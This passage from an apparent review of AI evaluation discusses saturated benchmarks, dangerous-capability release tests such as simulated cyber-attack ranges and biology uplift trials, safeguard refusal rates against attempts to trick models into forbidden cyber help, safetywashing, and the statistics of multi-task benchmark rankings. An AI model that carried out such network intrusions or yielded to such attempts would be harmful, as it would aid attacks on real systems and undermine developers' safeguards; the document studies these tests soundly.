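The cause was again narrow coverage, this time in the scoring rule. The tasks were real, but the tests checked only part of what a maintainer looks for. Saturation was not the cause, since even the best of these models failed about a third of the tasks. Faulty tests that reject good work, which OpenAI found in its audits, would lower the benchmark score, so they could not explain this gap. METR checked a small sample for such cases and found one in 27 tasks.

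METR does not conclude that the models were incapable of writing acceptable code. The models had one attempt and no feedback, while a human developer usually revises a change after review. Better instructions might also have prevented many of the complaints about style. On the other hand, METR asked the maintainers to overlook missing tests, which favored the models. The gap varied from 18 points for scikit-learn to 43 for pytest, where a single maintainer did all the reviewing.

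The result may help explain why open-source developers worked more slowly with AI in an earlier METR study, published in 2025. The slowdown surprised many experts because the best models at the time could solve 40 to 52% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified. METR considers it slightly less surprising if much of the code that passes the tests still needs work before a project can use it. Both studies used older models, and METR notes that newer ones might give different results.

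## When tests used in release decisions saturate

Before releasing a model, developers test it for dangerous abilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, breaking into computer networks or doing AI research without people. A low score is reassuring because a model that fails a practice problem easier than a real attack probably cannot carry out the real attack. A full score removes that reassurance, but it does not prove that the model is dangerous, because the real attack may be much harder than the test.

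| Result | Test of an ordinary ability | Test of a dangerous ability |
|---|---|---|
| Low score, although the testers tried hard to get a high one | The model is not ready for the task | The model probably cannot do this harm, so ordinary safeguards may be enough |
| Full score on a test easier than the real task | Researchers need a harder test to rank the best models | The developer cannot rule out the danger, and needs other evidence or stricter safeguards |
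| Full score on a test close to the real task | The model can probably do the task | The danger is probably real |

The middle row is the usual case of saturation. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 20% chance that a new model has some dangerous ability. A model with the ability would pass the test 98% of the time, and one without it 10% of the time. If the model fails, the chance that it is dangerous drops to

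0.20 × 0.02 ÷ (0.20 × 0.02 + 0.80 × 0.90) ≈ 0.6%

A few generations later, even models without the dangerous ability pass the same test 95% of the time. The new model passes too, and the chance is now

0.20 × 0.98 ÷ (0.20 × 0.98 + 0.80 × 0.95) ≈ 20.5%

The developer knows almost exactly as much as before the test.

A low score is reassuring only if the testers tried hard to bring out what the model can do. A model that refuses to attack a network will fail a hacking test even if it could have succeeded, so testers often switch off its safeguards. A developer who wants a low score on a weapons test may not try hard enough, whereas one who wants a high score on an ordinary benchmark such as MMLU may prepare the model too well.

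### What developers relied on instead

By the time Anthropic published its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6, a report on the model's capabilities and safety tests, most of the company's tests of whether a model could work autonomously had saturated. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* found that Anthropic had therefore based its judgment of Opus 4.6 mainly on a survey of 16 of its own staff. Anthropic concluded that the model could not easily automate the jobs of the company's entry-level researchers.

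Sixteen people is a small sample. Even if the company had picked them at random and all 16 had agreed, up to about 17% of the staff could have thought otherwise. The 16 were also judging their own employer's product, although few outsiders could have known the work as well.

When Anthropic assessed Claude Opus 5 in July 2026, it relied partly on comparison with an earlier model, Claude Mythos 5. It judged that Opus 5 was comparable to Mythos 5 at AI research and not close to replacing the company's scientists and engineers. It also judged that Opus 5 posed no greater chemical or biological risk than Mythos 5. But in the *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5, Anthropic had called its judgment that the model fell short of the higher biology threshold much less clear than for previous models. A comparison can only be as reassuring as the judgment about the older model, and small increases can add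 up to a large one without any single comparison looking alarming.

In cybersecurity, the public tests saturated first. Claude Mythos Preview, from April 2026, was the first model to complete every task in Cybench, according to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. *Overview*, an outside summary of the model's system card, reports that perfect score alongside results from a harder custom test involving the Firefox browser, on which Mythos Preview succeeded 84% of the time and Opus 4.6 15.2%. Axios, citing the system card for OpenAI's GPT-5.5, reported that the model completed 96.3% of a set of security puzzles. The later GPT-6 Astra got a perfect score on ExploitBench, a test that uses known software flaws. SecurityWeek reports that OpenAI also tested Astra on recently disclosed flaws, and that the model found two previously unknown ones in the process.

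Biology decisions rely more on people. The contents of the Mythos Preview card list automated tests, attempts by experts to draw out dangerous help, and two trials of how much the model helps people, which Anthropic calls "uplift" trials. *Section 2*, another outside summary of that card, explains that Anthropic had just moved away from strict thresholds toward overall assessments of risk. The company still considered catastrophic risks low, but reaching that conclusion took judgment because the model had saturated many of the concrete tests.

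Anthropic judges its models against two biology thresholds. A model crosses the lower one if it can give someone with basic technical training meaningful help with known weapons. It crosses the higher one if it can substitute for the rare experts needed to develop new weapons. In September 2026, Anthropic placed Claude Mythos 5.1 between the two, "with some uncertainty".

Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, quotes results from a trial with that model's successor. Teams had 16 hours to work on one of two scenarios. Of the 32 participants, 27 believed they could not have finished in time without the model. Graders estimated that reproducing the work without it would take 15 working days, up from 8.4 for an earlier model. Yet no team's plan scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the model often misjudged how new an idea was.

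The trial can still provide some reassurance because a feasibility score of 3 out of 10, unlike a perfect score on a puzzle set, leaves plenty of room for a more dangerous model to score higher. The participants' own estimates are weaker evidence, since people can misjudge what they could have done without help. Mowshowitz agrees that the model falls below the higher threshold but complains that Anthropic has not made clear what result would have crossed it.

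### The AI Security Institute's simulated networks

Harder tests do not always stay hard. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests leading models, builds "cyber ranges", which are simulated computer networks that a model has to break into without human help. In April 2026, the institute reported that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete The Last Ones, a simulated 32-step attack on a small, weakly defended company network. The institute estimated that the attack would take people 20 hours.

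*Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts* reports that a newer version of Mythos Preview later did better, and also gives the result for GPT-5.5. The AI Security Institute meanwhile built a much harder range, Zero Energy, and published the first results on December 1 in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026).

| Range | Model | Runs in which it succeeded |
|---|---|---|
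| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | None |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

With ten runs each, the difference between three successes and six could easily be chance. The difference between GPT-5.6 Sol and the two Astra models could not. (GPT-6 Astra had a twelfth run, which an unrelated technical fault cut short.)

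Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that the institute tested GPT-6.2 Astra from November 10 to 13, about seven months after announcing the first success on the small network. Zero Energy had taken five months to design, build and secure, and Henry de Zoete, the institute's chief executive, had expected it to last "for a lot longer".

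The earlier ranges contained a weakness for models to find. Zero Energy had no deliberate way in, and its designers followed many standard defensive practices. But several conditions made the test easier than a real attack, or at least different from one:

- The institute had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, so the results do not describe the public versions.
- The network had automated defenses but no security team watching for intruders and responding.
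- A setup error gave the models more access at the start than the institute had intended, though no login credentials.
- The network was smaller than most companies' and had no cloud systems or real users. This left fewer ways in but also less to search through.

Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that the next version of the test will have two starting points, one outside the network and one inside. That should show how much the setup error helped the model.

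GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all twelve runs, which implies, at 95% confidence, that it would succeed on this network at least 78% of the time. The runs are much weaker evidence about other networks, because they all used this one.

Still, this full score is stronger evidence of danger than a full score on Cybench. OpenAI's highest cyber risk level, "Critical", includes models that can devise and carry out a new attack on a well-defended target given only a general goal. Zero Energy comes fairly close to testing that directly, and the institute considers its results to support OpenAI's decision to put both Astra models at this level. The range is also still somewhat useful for comparing the two models, since GPT-6.2 Astra's median successful run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra.

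### Whether safety benchmarks follow general ability

Once a developer accepts that a model may be dangerous, the argument for releasing it depends more on safeguards, and a high score on a safeguard test supports release. OpenAI reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a test where people or programs try to trick a model into giving forbidden cyber help, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. That is a large improvement, but if each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of working, someone who made ten attempts would have about a 59% chance of succeeding at least once. This calculation leaves out OpenAI's account monitoring and the tighter limits it places on accounts it considers risky.

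A rising safety score can also mislead even when nobody has gamed the test. *Safetywashing* (Ren et al., 2024) compared scores on safety benchmarks with general ability across dozens of models. Many of the benchmarks correlated strongly with both general ability and the amount of computing power used in training. A developer could therefore build a larger model without working specifically on safety and present its higher scores as safety progress, which Ren and colleagues call "safetywashing". They propose that safety research focus on goals that can be empirically separated from general improvements.

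Suppose a safety benchmark has a correlation of 0.9 with general ability. Ability then accounts for 0.9², or 81%, of the variation in its scores. The other 19% includes noise as well as any effect of separate work on safety. Higher scores can still reflect a real benefit, since users are safer if a more able model gives fewer wrong answers about medicines, whatever the reason. The criticism is that safety work may get credit for gains that came from general ability, and that the trend may not continue for a more able model with more harmful goals or weaker safeguards.

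Evidence that dangerous abilities are linked to general ability has grown since 2024. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports the AI Security Institute's view that models increasingly acquire attack skills as a by-product of better programming and autonomy. Anthropic gives much the same explanation for Opus 5, which it did not train specifically for cyber tasks. If so, developers can't avoid these abilities just by not training for them, but scores on general tests may give some advance notice.

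Other results suggest that safety scores can reflect something besides ability. Once researchers accounted for the common factor, TruthfulQA scores tended to be lower when common-sense scores were higher. Astra's higher refusal rate may be another example, since OpenAI attributes it partly to new training techniques. But Astra is also the more able model, and comparing two models cannot separate the effect of the techniques from that of ability.

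### What a full score should lead to

One answer is that a developer who can no longer rule out a danger should act as if it were real. In 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under stricter safeguards because it could not rule out that the model would give significant help with weapons (*System card*, 2025). In August 2026, OpenAI said it could not rule out the Critical level for Astra, then unreleased, and scaled up its security controls and its testing of safeguards.

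The argument for this policy is that the possible harm is much larger than the cost of precautions. If precautions cost *C* and would prevent a harm of size *H*, they are worth taking whenever the chance of danger is above *C*/*H*. If the harm is fifty times the cost, this threshold is 2%. In the example at the start of the section, the chance of danger was 20.5% after the uninformative full score, well above the threshold.

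Tests now saturate so quickly that the rule could soon apply to every new model. Strict safeguards also hinder legitimate work, such as finding flaws so they can be fixed. A developer can escape the rule by adopting a harder test. This is reasonable unless the test is harder than the real attack, in which case a dangerous model may fail it and look safe.

Other people read a full score mainly as a sign that the test was easy. Constantin (2026) reports in *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing the tests* that David Slater, a co-founder of the security firm Armadin, dismissed the public cyber tests as "useless" by late 2025, after the firm's agents had beaten all of them within four weeks. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* suggests that puzzle-style tests may be nearly saturated and recommends testing on networks with active defenders. This criticism of the tests is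 sound, and results from harder ones partly support it. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the model-testing security company Irregular, found that Astra solved 20 of 22 small, well-defined challenges at least once but none of the "Elite" challenges on real software and hardware.

However, showing that a test was easy does not restore the reassurance it used to provide. It is a reason to run a better test before deciding on release, and Zero Energy was an attempt at one. The institute treats its results as a minimum estimate of a model's capability, since a model may be able to do more than a single network requires.

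Mowshowitz also worries that such tests may not catch a sudden change in ability in advance, because each new model does a little better than the last until someone works out how to get around the models' remaining weaknesses. In *Claude Opus 4.6*, Mowshowitz had supported that model's release but warned that Anthropic's process was "breaking down".

The jump on Zero Energy, from no successes to success in every completed run, looks like the kind of change Mowshowitz fears. Some of its suddenness may come from scoring only complete attacks. Suppose an attack has 32 steps, all of which must succeed, and failures are independent:

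| Success rate on each step | Chance of completing all 32 |
|---|---|
| 90% | 3% |
| 96% | 27% |
| 99% | 72% |

A modest improvement on each step raises the chance of completing the whole attack from almost zero to better than even. These figures are only illustrative, because real models can retry a failed step. Counting the steps completed can still show progress that would be missed by counting only complete attacks. Mythos Preview completed only three of its ten attacks on The Last Ones, but it got through an average of 22 of the 32 steps. An average over several scenarios can also change more gradually than the result on a single network. On Irregular's multi-stage scenarios, the average success rate rose from 27% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 59% for GPT-6 Astra, while on Zero Energy, Sol had no successes and Astra succeeded in all 11 attempts.

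Counting steps would therefore give testers earlier warning of gradual improvement. It would not help if the change came from outside the model, for example if a user found a better way to combine the model with other tools. Developers can allow for such changes only by tightening safeguards while a model still fails some of the test.

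## What benchmarks that span many domains add

When a release test saturates, developers look for a harder one. Researchers have proposed doing the same when ordinary benchmarks saturate, and they usually also propose testing many more kinds of task. A harder test can separate models that all score near the ceiling of the old one. Testing more broadly can also reveal failures on tasks, or among groups of users, that nobody had tested before.

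### The case for difficulty and breadth

Bowman and Dahl (2021), in *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?*, made the case for difficulty. Bowman had helped create GLUE and SuperGLUE, and by then models had effectively saturated both. (Even when SuperGLUE was new, its creators had to leave out most of the tasks that other researchers submitted, because BERT already did as well on them as a majority vote of human annotators.) They set four conditions for a good benchmark:

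- A clearly higher score should be strong evidence that a model is better at the task. The test therefore has to cover the full range of language in its subject area and leave no shortcuts.
- The labels should be correct, and the scoring should allow for questions on which reasonable people disagree.
- The test should be large enough, or hard enough, to detect any difference that matters.
- The benchmark should reveal harmful social biases and not reward them.

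Bowman and Dahl point out that going from 98% to 98.1% removes the same share of errors as going from 80% to 81%, but is much harder to detect. They put the extra test data needed at two orders of magnitude. The usual formula gives a smaller figure. The number of questions needed is proportional to *s*(1 − *s*) ÷ gap², so the ratio is

(0.98 × 0.02 ÷ 0.001²) ÷ (0.80 × 0.20 ÷ 0.01²) ≈ 12

Even twelve times as many questions can be expensive. By one estimate, 500,000 examples with ten human labels each would cost over $1 million at $15 an hour. A harder test needs fewer questions if its labels are reliable.

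Some researchers oppose a popular way to make a test harder, which is to keep only the questions that an existing model gets wrong. Such a test leaves out whatever that model already does well. It also rewards models for being different, because a new model that makes just as many mistakes as the old one, but on other questions, will look much better when the questions it would have missed are not in the test. Humanity's Last Exam used a filter of this kind.

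Ott and colleagues recommend benchmarks with several parts that cover different kinds of task, so that highly specialized models cannot saturate them quickly, and they advise against combining the parts into one number. They also want benchmark creators to start from what users need. When they compared the needs of medical staff with the available medical benchmarks, they found no benchmark for some of the most urgent needs, such as help with documentation. But they did not test whether broad benchmarks last longer, and GLUE, which has nine tasks, lasted only about fifteen months.

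BIG-bench is much broader, with more than 200 tasks that several hundred researchers contributed in 2022, from finding a checkmate in one move to guessing a film from a row of emoji. The researchers aimed for tasks too hard for the language models of the time, and those models scored far below people on most of them. Later that year, Google researchers picked out 23 tasks on which models still trailed the average person and called the set BIG-Bench Hard. By early 2025, leading models had near-perfect scores on many of those 23 tasks, and Google DeepMind released BIG-Bench Extra Hard. A benchmark with many tasks can evidently still saturate when models improve at nearly all of them together.

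WILDS, which Koh, Sagawa and colleagues released in 2021, is broad in a different way, because in most of its ten datasets the task stays the same while the source of the data changes. A model might have to find tumors in tissue from a new hospital, classify land use in satellite images of other regions and years, or predict the star ratings of product reviews by new users. An ordinary classifier was right about 93% of the time on tissue from familiar hospitals and about 70% on tissue from a new one. On the reviews, average accuracy was about 72%, but for one user in ten it was about 54% or lower.

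Miller and colleagues' contrasting results on satellite images and breast-cancer tissue both used data from WILDS. If the suite had included only one of these datasets, the results would have suggested a general rule about distribution shift that the other dataset contradicts.

### What HELM exposed

*Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (HELM), by Liang, Bommasani and colleagues at Stanford University (2022), tested 30 prominent language models using 16 core scenarios, each a combination of a task, a subject area and a language. All the scenarios were in English. In the published results the team could find, earlier researchers had tested each model on an average of 17.9% of these scenarios, or about three, and some models had no scenario in common. HELM raised the average to 96.0% and gave every model the same prompts.

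The team used seven metrics, including accuracy. They added typos to the questions to measure robustness and rewrote them in other dialects to measure fairness. They also measured calibration, which is how well a model's confidence matches its rate of right answers, along with bias, toxic language and efficiency. They could measure 98 of the 112 combinations of scenario and metric.

Several models turned out to have large weaknesses that their ordinary scores did not reveal:

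| Test | Model | Ordinary score | Score under the other condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions about stories | TNLG v2 | 72.6% | 38.9% with typos and similar changes |
| Spotting toxic comments that mention Black people | OPT | 51.3% | 8.8% with such changes |
| Spotting toxic comments that mention White people | OPT | 50.8% | 24.3% with such changes |
| Choosing the likely continuation of a text | OPT | 79.1%, with each choice in a separate prompt | 30.2%, with all choices in one prompt |

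HELM's robustness score is a model's worst result over several versions of a question, so some drop from the ordinary score is expected. That cannot explain why OPT's score dropped so much more for comments about Black people than for comments about White people, when its ordinary scores for the two groups were almost equal. OPT also predicted text in a collection of tweets better than the other models did, but it needed about 40% more bits per byte for African American English than for White English.

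On BBQ, a test of social bias, OpenAI's text-davinci-002 was the most accurate model by a wide margin, at 89.5%. But the three most accurate models were also the only ones whose bias matched common social prejudices when a question did not contain enough information to answer it. Text-davinci-002 also did well on most of RAFT, a mixed set of classification tasks, but it scored 40.8% on the task of screening papers for a systematic review, where several other models scored 97.5%.

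These findings support the case for breadth, but HELM also found that more accurate models were mostly more robust and fairer by its measures across the scenarios. The additional metrics would therefore seldom have changed which model someone chose, though they were much more useful for finding out how that model could go wrong.

The figures are also out of date. The best GSM8K score in HELM was 52.1%, far below the scores of later models, so current models may not have OPT's particular weaknesses.

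### After HELM

A year later, Liang, Mai and colleagues (2023) called the original "quite heavyweight" and replaced it with a smaller version, *HELM Lite*. They dropped the altered questions because the robustness and fairness scores closely followed accuracy. They also dropped calibration, because probabilities were unavailable for many newer commercial models, and a search task that cost too much to run. They added medicine, law and translation.

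HELM Lite therefore covered more subjects but tested for fewer kinds of failure. Dropping a metric that correlates with accuracy makes sense if the aim is to rank models. But HELM Lite would not have shown that TNLG v2, the third most accurate model on the story questions, lost almost half its score when the text contained typos.

Its results did show that the best model overall may not be the best at a given task. GPT-4 came first overall, but Yi 34B was best at answering questions about stories, Llama 2 70B at answering search queries without a reference text, and Palmyra X V3 at translation.

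Stanford CRFM's *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models (HELM)* now lists separate leaderboards for areas such as medicine and finance, as well as studies of models that work with images and sound. The original HELM was restricted to English, which a later leaderboard, Stanford CRFM's *HELM Arabic* (2025), addressed. It reports that a commercial model, Arabic.AI's LLM-X, came first overall and led on six of the individual tests. Four of the top ten were multilingual models with openly available weights, and the best of these, Qwen3 235B, had a mean score of 0.786. Open models built specifically for Arabic did worse, though the newest family among them was more than a year old.

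On June 1, 2026, HELM entered maintenance mode. Its leaderboards remain online but will not receive new evaluations, according to HELM's *Maintenance Mode Policy*. Some tests may stop working as companies withdraw models or change their APIs. Commercial rankings such as Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index now serve part of HELM's purpose.

*Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (2026) is a newer and broader evaluation, this time of AI agents. It reports results for 16 systems on more than 50 benchmarks, with a total of 5,896 tasks in areas including web research and cybersecurity. When each benchmark counts as one score, the first principal component explains 67.1% of the variation between systems, in line with the common factor in other language-model scores. It explains only 32.0% when each task counts separately. The paper concludes that averaging removes information about separate abilities.

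Some of that information is just noise, because the result of one task depends more on luck than an average over a hundred tasks does. But noise cannot be the whole explanation. The first component's share is roughly the average correlation between the scores, so two tasks have a correlation of about 0.32. If tasks had only one ability in common, plus independent noise, two benchmarks of 100 tasks each would have a correlation of about

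100 × 0.32 ÷ (1 + 99 × 0.32) ≈ 0.98

because averaging would cancel most of the noise. The benchmarks agree much less than that, so the systems really do have different strengths in different areas. An agent that leads on one benchmark may not be the best choice for work that resembles another.

### Whether any collection can stand for general ability

In *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (2021), Inioluwa Deborah Raji, Emily Bender and colleagues objected to the idea of a general benchmark. The title comes from a Sesame Street picture book in which Grover visits a museum that supposedly contains everything. Its rooms hold an arbitrary assortment of things, and a door marked "Everything Else" leads outside. Raji and colleagues argue that ImageNet and GLUE are like this museum because particular people collected each dataset at a particular time for particular purposes,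 so a score on it cannot measure general visual or language ability. They recommend tying benchmarks to specific tasks and limiting claims accordingly.

The objection is also statistical, because nobody can describe the full range of intelligent behavior, let alone sample questions from it. Going from nine tasks to 200 does not help, because the 200 are still whatever tasks people happened to propose.

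HELM's designers partly accept this. They started from a list of possible uses and qualities, chose some of them, and published what was missing, such as question answering in neglected English dialects, so readers can at least see which claims the benchmark does not support. A broad suite may measure something general, since a few common factors predict scores on many benchmarks. However, those benchmarks are mostly tests of the same kind, so this doesn't show that a model with high exam scores will be good at, say, helping nurses with documentation.

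Raji and colleagues are right that a high score on a broad suite does not establish general ability. Broad suites are still useful for finding failures, since a single counterexample shows that a model is not good at everything.

### How the choice of tasks picks the winner

Even people who make no claims about general ability have to decide which tasks to include. In *The Benchmark Lottery*, Dehghani, Tay and colleagues (2021) studied how much this decision affects the ranking. They re-ranked about 55 models by their SuperGLUE scores, using only some of its eight tasks. Across the 70 possible sets of four tasks, six different models came first, and almost 60 of the 70 rankings differed from one another in the top three places.

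Most of these models were variants of one design, so the margin for first place was presumably often small. It is also somewhat reassuring that only six of the 55 ever came first, since the choice of tasks only changed which of a few strong models won.

The disagreement was greater on more varied suites. VTAB has 19 image tasks, including medical scans, satellite pictures and judging distances in simulated scenes. Across 32 models, the average rank correlation (Kendall's tau) between one task and the whole suite was about 0.60, so a typical task put about 80% of model pairs in the same order as the whole suite did. Some tasks correlated negatively with the whole suite.

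On Long Range Arena, a suite for models that process long inputs, the overall winner won by doing well on all five tasks that Dehghani and colleagues list, without coming first on any of them. They point out that averaging always favors all-round models, although a user with only one task may be better off with a specialist.

They also describe how a choice of tasks can perpetuate itself. Reviewers ask for results on a well-known suite, so researchers develop methods that do well on it. Most of GLUE's tasks involve comparing two pieces of text, which favors models that process both texts together. If GLUE had used other, equally reasonable tasks, researchers might have put more work into other designs.

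*Position* (2026) suggests publishing more than a mean score, including how many tasks a model wins and whether its lead depends on just a few of them. If the overall winner loses most tasks, a reader can see that the choice of tasks matters. However, these figures do not explain why a model loses many tasks, which can happen because it is weak or because the tasks reward conflicting abilities.

### Cost and the easy questions

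Testing 30 models for HELM took 4,939 runs, $38,001 in fees for commercial models and about 19,500 GPU hours. This is far less than training a large model costs, but evaluators have to pay again for each new model, and testing agents can cost more because an agent may take many steps to finish a single task.

One way to save money is to run only part of a test. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (2026) compares ways of choosing the part and favors tasks of medium difficulty. On benchmarks with enough of these tasks, the ranking they produced always had a correlation above 0.87 with the ranking from the full test. On SciCode, a set of scientific programming problems with few medium tasks, the correlation fell as low as 0.56. Another method, choosing the tasks that best reproduced past rankings, may not suit new agents because it is fitted to old ones. Its correlation was 0.99 on one benchmark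 but fell to 0.48 on SciCode.

Tasks of medium difficulty preserve the ranking because agents differ most on them. Leaving out a task that every agent solves saves money and does not change the order. But evaluators need such tasks to notice when a new agent has lost an ability that all the earlier ones had.

Very hard tests have the same gap. Nobody could have used scores on the expert questions of Humanity's Last Exam to predict the failures in Humanity's First Exam, whose questions people find easy. A suite can include both easy and hard questions, but it needs to report results on the easy ones separately. If they make up half of the test and the leading models get 97% of them right, they will hardly affect the ranking.

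### Averaging scores or ranks

A suite with many tasks needs some way to arrive at an overall ranking, if it is to have one. The simplest is to average each model's scores. Another is to rank the models on each task and average the ranks. The two methods can name different winners:

| | Mathematics | Reading | Programming | Average score | Average rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 95 | 60 | 61 | 72 | 1.67 |
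| Model B | 70 | 62 | 63 | 65 | 1.33 |
| Model C | 60 | 58 | 59 | 59 | 3.00 |

Model A wins on average score because of its 25-point lead in mathematics. Model B wins on average rank because it comes first on two of the three tasks, though by only two points each time. Averaging scores gives the most influence to the task on which scores differ most, while averaging ranks treats a two-point lead the same as a 25-point lead. Neither method considers which lead would matter more to a user.

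Dehghani and colleagues note that AI agents score orders of magnitude higher than people on a few Atari video games, such as Atlantis. These games dominate the mean score across all the games, so many researchers now report the median.

HELM and HELM Lite used the mean win rate, which is the share of other models that a model beats, averaged over the scenarios. It produces the same order as average rank. Liang and colleagues preferred it to an average score, which is hard to interpret because HELM's scenarios use different scoring rules. They acknowledged that a win rate depends on which other models are in the comparison. It also depends on how the designers group the data into scenarios. *Efficient Benchmarking of Language Models* (2023) notes that HELM treated RAFT as a single scenario, although it contains several datasets. If each dataset had counted as its own scenario, RAFT would have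 had several times the weight.

Because win rates and average ranks depend on the other models, adding a weak model can reverse the order of two better ones. In this example, three models take five tasks, and then a fourth model, D, joins them:

| Tasks | Order without D | Order with D |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | A, C, B | A, C, D, B |
| 3 and 4 | B, C, A | B, C, A, D |
| 5 | B, A, C | B, A, C, D |

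| | Average rank without D | Average rank with D |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Model B | 1.8 | 2.2 |
| Model C | 2.2 | 2.2 |
| Model D | | 3.6 |

Model D loses to A and C on every task and comes last overall. But it beats B on the two tasks where B is weakest, which lowers B's rank by one on each. A then overtakes B for first place, although neither model has changed and B still beats A on three of the five tasks. Averaging scores avoids this problem because one model's average does not depend on the other models.

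### Diverse tasks and stable rankings

Zhang and Hardt (2024), in *Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks*, compare a multi-task benchmark to an election in which the tasks are voters and the models are candidates. A theorem by the economist Kenneth Arrow then applies to benchmarks that use only ranks. With three or more models, no method can handle every possible combination of task rankings and also meet three reasonable conditions:

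- No single task always decides the result.
- If every task puts A above B, the overall ranking does too.
- The overall order of A and B depends only on how each task orders A and B.

The mean win rate violates the last condition, as the example of model D showed. Arrow's theorem does not establish how serious the problem is in practice, and it does not cover averages of scores. Zhang and Hardt therefore defined two measures and applied them to 18 existing benchmarks.

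They call a benchmark diverse if its tasks disagree about the ranking:

diversity = 1 − 12*S* ÷ (*n*²(*m*³ − *m*))

Here *n* is the number of tasks, *m* is the number of models, and *S* is the sum of the squared differences between each model's total rank over all tasks and the average of these totals. If the models rank in the same order on every task, diversity is 0. In the example with five tasks, the totals before D is added are 10, 9 and 11, so *S* is 2 and diversity is 1 − 24/600 = 0.96, which is close to the maximum.

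Sensitivity is how far the overall ranking can move after changes that should not matter. For benchmarks that average ranks, Zhang and Hardt started with the top fifth of the models and added others from the rest. For benchmarks that average scores, they replaced some of a task's labels with random ones. This shrinks all the gaps between models on that task in the same proportion, so the models should stay in the same order on it, but the task has less influence on the overall average. They searched for the mixture of random labels that changed the overall ranking most.

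| | Diversity | Pairs of models that changed order | Largest move by one model |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenLLM (6 tasks, 100 models) | 0.82 | 54% | 85 places |
| GLUE (9 tasks, 87 models) | 0.16 | 11% | 62 places |
| SuperGLUE (8 tasks, 28 models) | 0.13 | 12% | 9 places |

Benchmarks with more diverse tasks had less stable rankings. Among benchmarks that average scores, the correlation between task diversity and the share of model pairs that changed order was 0.96. Zhang and Hardt found the same kind of trade-off in benchmarks that average ranks.

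These are worst cases, because the search was designed to find the most disruptive combination and could make up to 99% of a task's labels random, sometimes more, which almost removes the task from the benchmark. Part of the trade-off is also mathematically unavoidable, since changing the weights of the tasks cannot alter the result if the models rank in the same order on every task. Diversity in this sense is not the same as good coverage, because noisy scores can also make the rankings differ between tasks. A reference benchmark with entirely random scores had the highest diversity.

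When models rank differently on different tasks, the overall ranking depends heavily on how much each task counts, and no formula can set the weights for a user who cares mostly about one task. Designers could make the ranking more stable by keeping only tasks on which models rank similarly, but the suite would lose the breadth it was built to provide.

Reversals like the one in the example occur in real data. In *Beyond Arrow*, Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues (2026) ranked models on HELM's version of MMLU by averaging their ranks for accuracy, speed and output length, treating each metric as a voter. On high-school world history, they added Llama-2, which was less accurate than all 15 models already ranked. Claude 3 Opus then fell from third place to fifth, behind GPT-3.5, which it had previously outranked. They found such reversals in 44 of the 57 subjects.

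Majority voting between the metrics can fail to produce a ranking. In formal logic, GPT-4 beat Qwen1.5 on two of the three metrics, Qwen1.5 beat GPT-3.5 on two, and GPT-3.5 beat GPT-4 on two. Gordienko and colleagues searched through different sets of three metrics and found such cycles in 51 subjects.

They also identified conditions under which circles cannot occur. One is that the models can be lined up, for example from fast to accurate, so that on each metric one model ranks highest and the others rank lower the farther they are from it on either side. This held for all 57 subjects in 1,426 of the 3,486 combinations of models and metrics they checked, or 41%. Benchmark designers can test for this condition before publishing a combined ranking.

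### Evidence for the remedies

Of the usual remedies, reporting scores by slice has the most direct evidence. Gender Shades and HELM both found large failures that an average had hidden. Some evidence also suggests that publishing such scores leads companies to fix the failures. When Raji and Buolamwini retested the three face-analysis services in 2018, the error rates for darker-skinned women had fallen by 17.7 to 30.4 percentage points. The largest gains were for the group whose errors the audit had made public, though the companies might have improved their products anyway.

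Scores on separate slices of a benchmark are useful only if researchers report them. SuperGLUE requires researchers to run a gender bias test before they can see their other results, but Bowman and Dahl found that most papers left out the bias score. They consider showing researchers only a combined score that includes the bias tests. This would stop researchers from omitting a poor bias score, but it would also remove the detail that makes slices useful.

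Renewing the questions is a good way to detect memorized answers, as GSM1k's new arithmetic problems did for some models. The evidence that it keeps a leaderboard fair is weaker. On Chatbot Arena, people can ask new questions every day and vote on the models' answers, but *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) reports that providers with more models on the leaderboard tended to have higher top scores. This may be because better-funded companies build both more models and better ones, but a provider that enters many models also has more chances to score high by luck and to learn what voters like. Ott and colleagues doubt that constant renewal is practical for most benchmarks.

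Larger tests reduce sampling error. This follows from statistical theory and hardly needs experiments, but it doesn't address other kinds of error. For a fixed number of examples, covering more tasks also leaves fewer examples for each. HELM's core ranking used about 65,000 examples. Divided equally among 16 scenarios, they would provide about 4,060 per scenario, and a score of 80% on one scenario would have a standard error of 0.6 points. Divided among 200 tasks, they would provide 325 per task, and the standard error would be 2.2 points. The overall average would be about as precise as before, but the scores for individual tasks, where failures show up, would be much less precise.

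Rules for retiring benchmarks have the least evidence supporting them. Artificial Analysis replaces tests often, but nobody seems to have compared fields that retire benchmarks by a rule with fields that don't. Such a rule is also hard to write. Akhtar and colleagues' saturation index could provide a threshold, but a different version of the formula would put most benchmarks in another category. A new test can also have serious faults, as OpenAI discovered after recommending SWE-Bench Pro.

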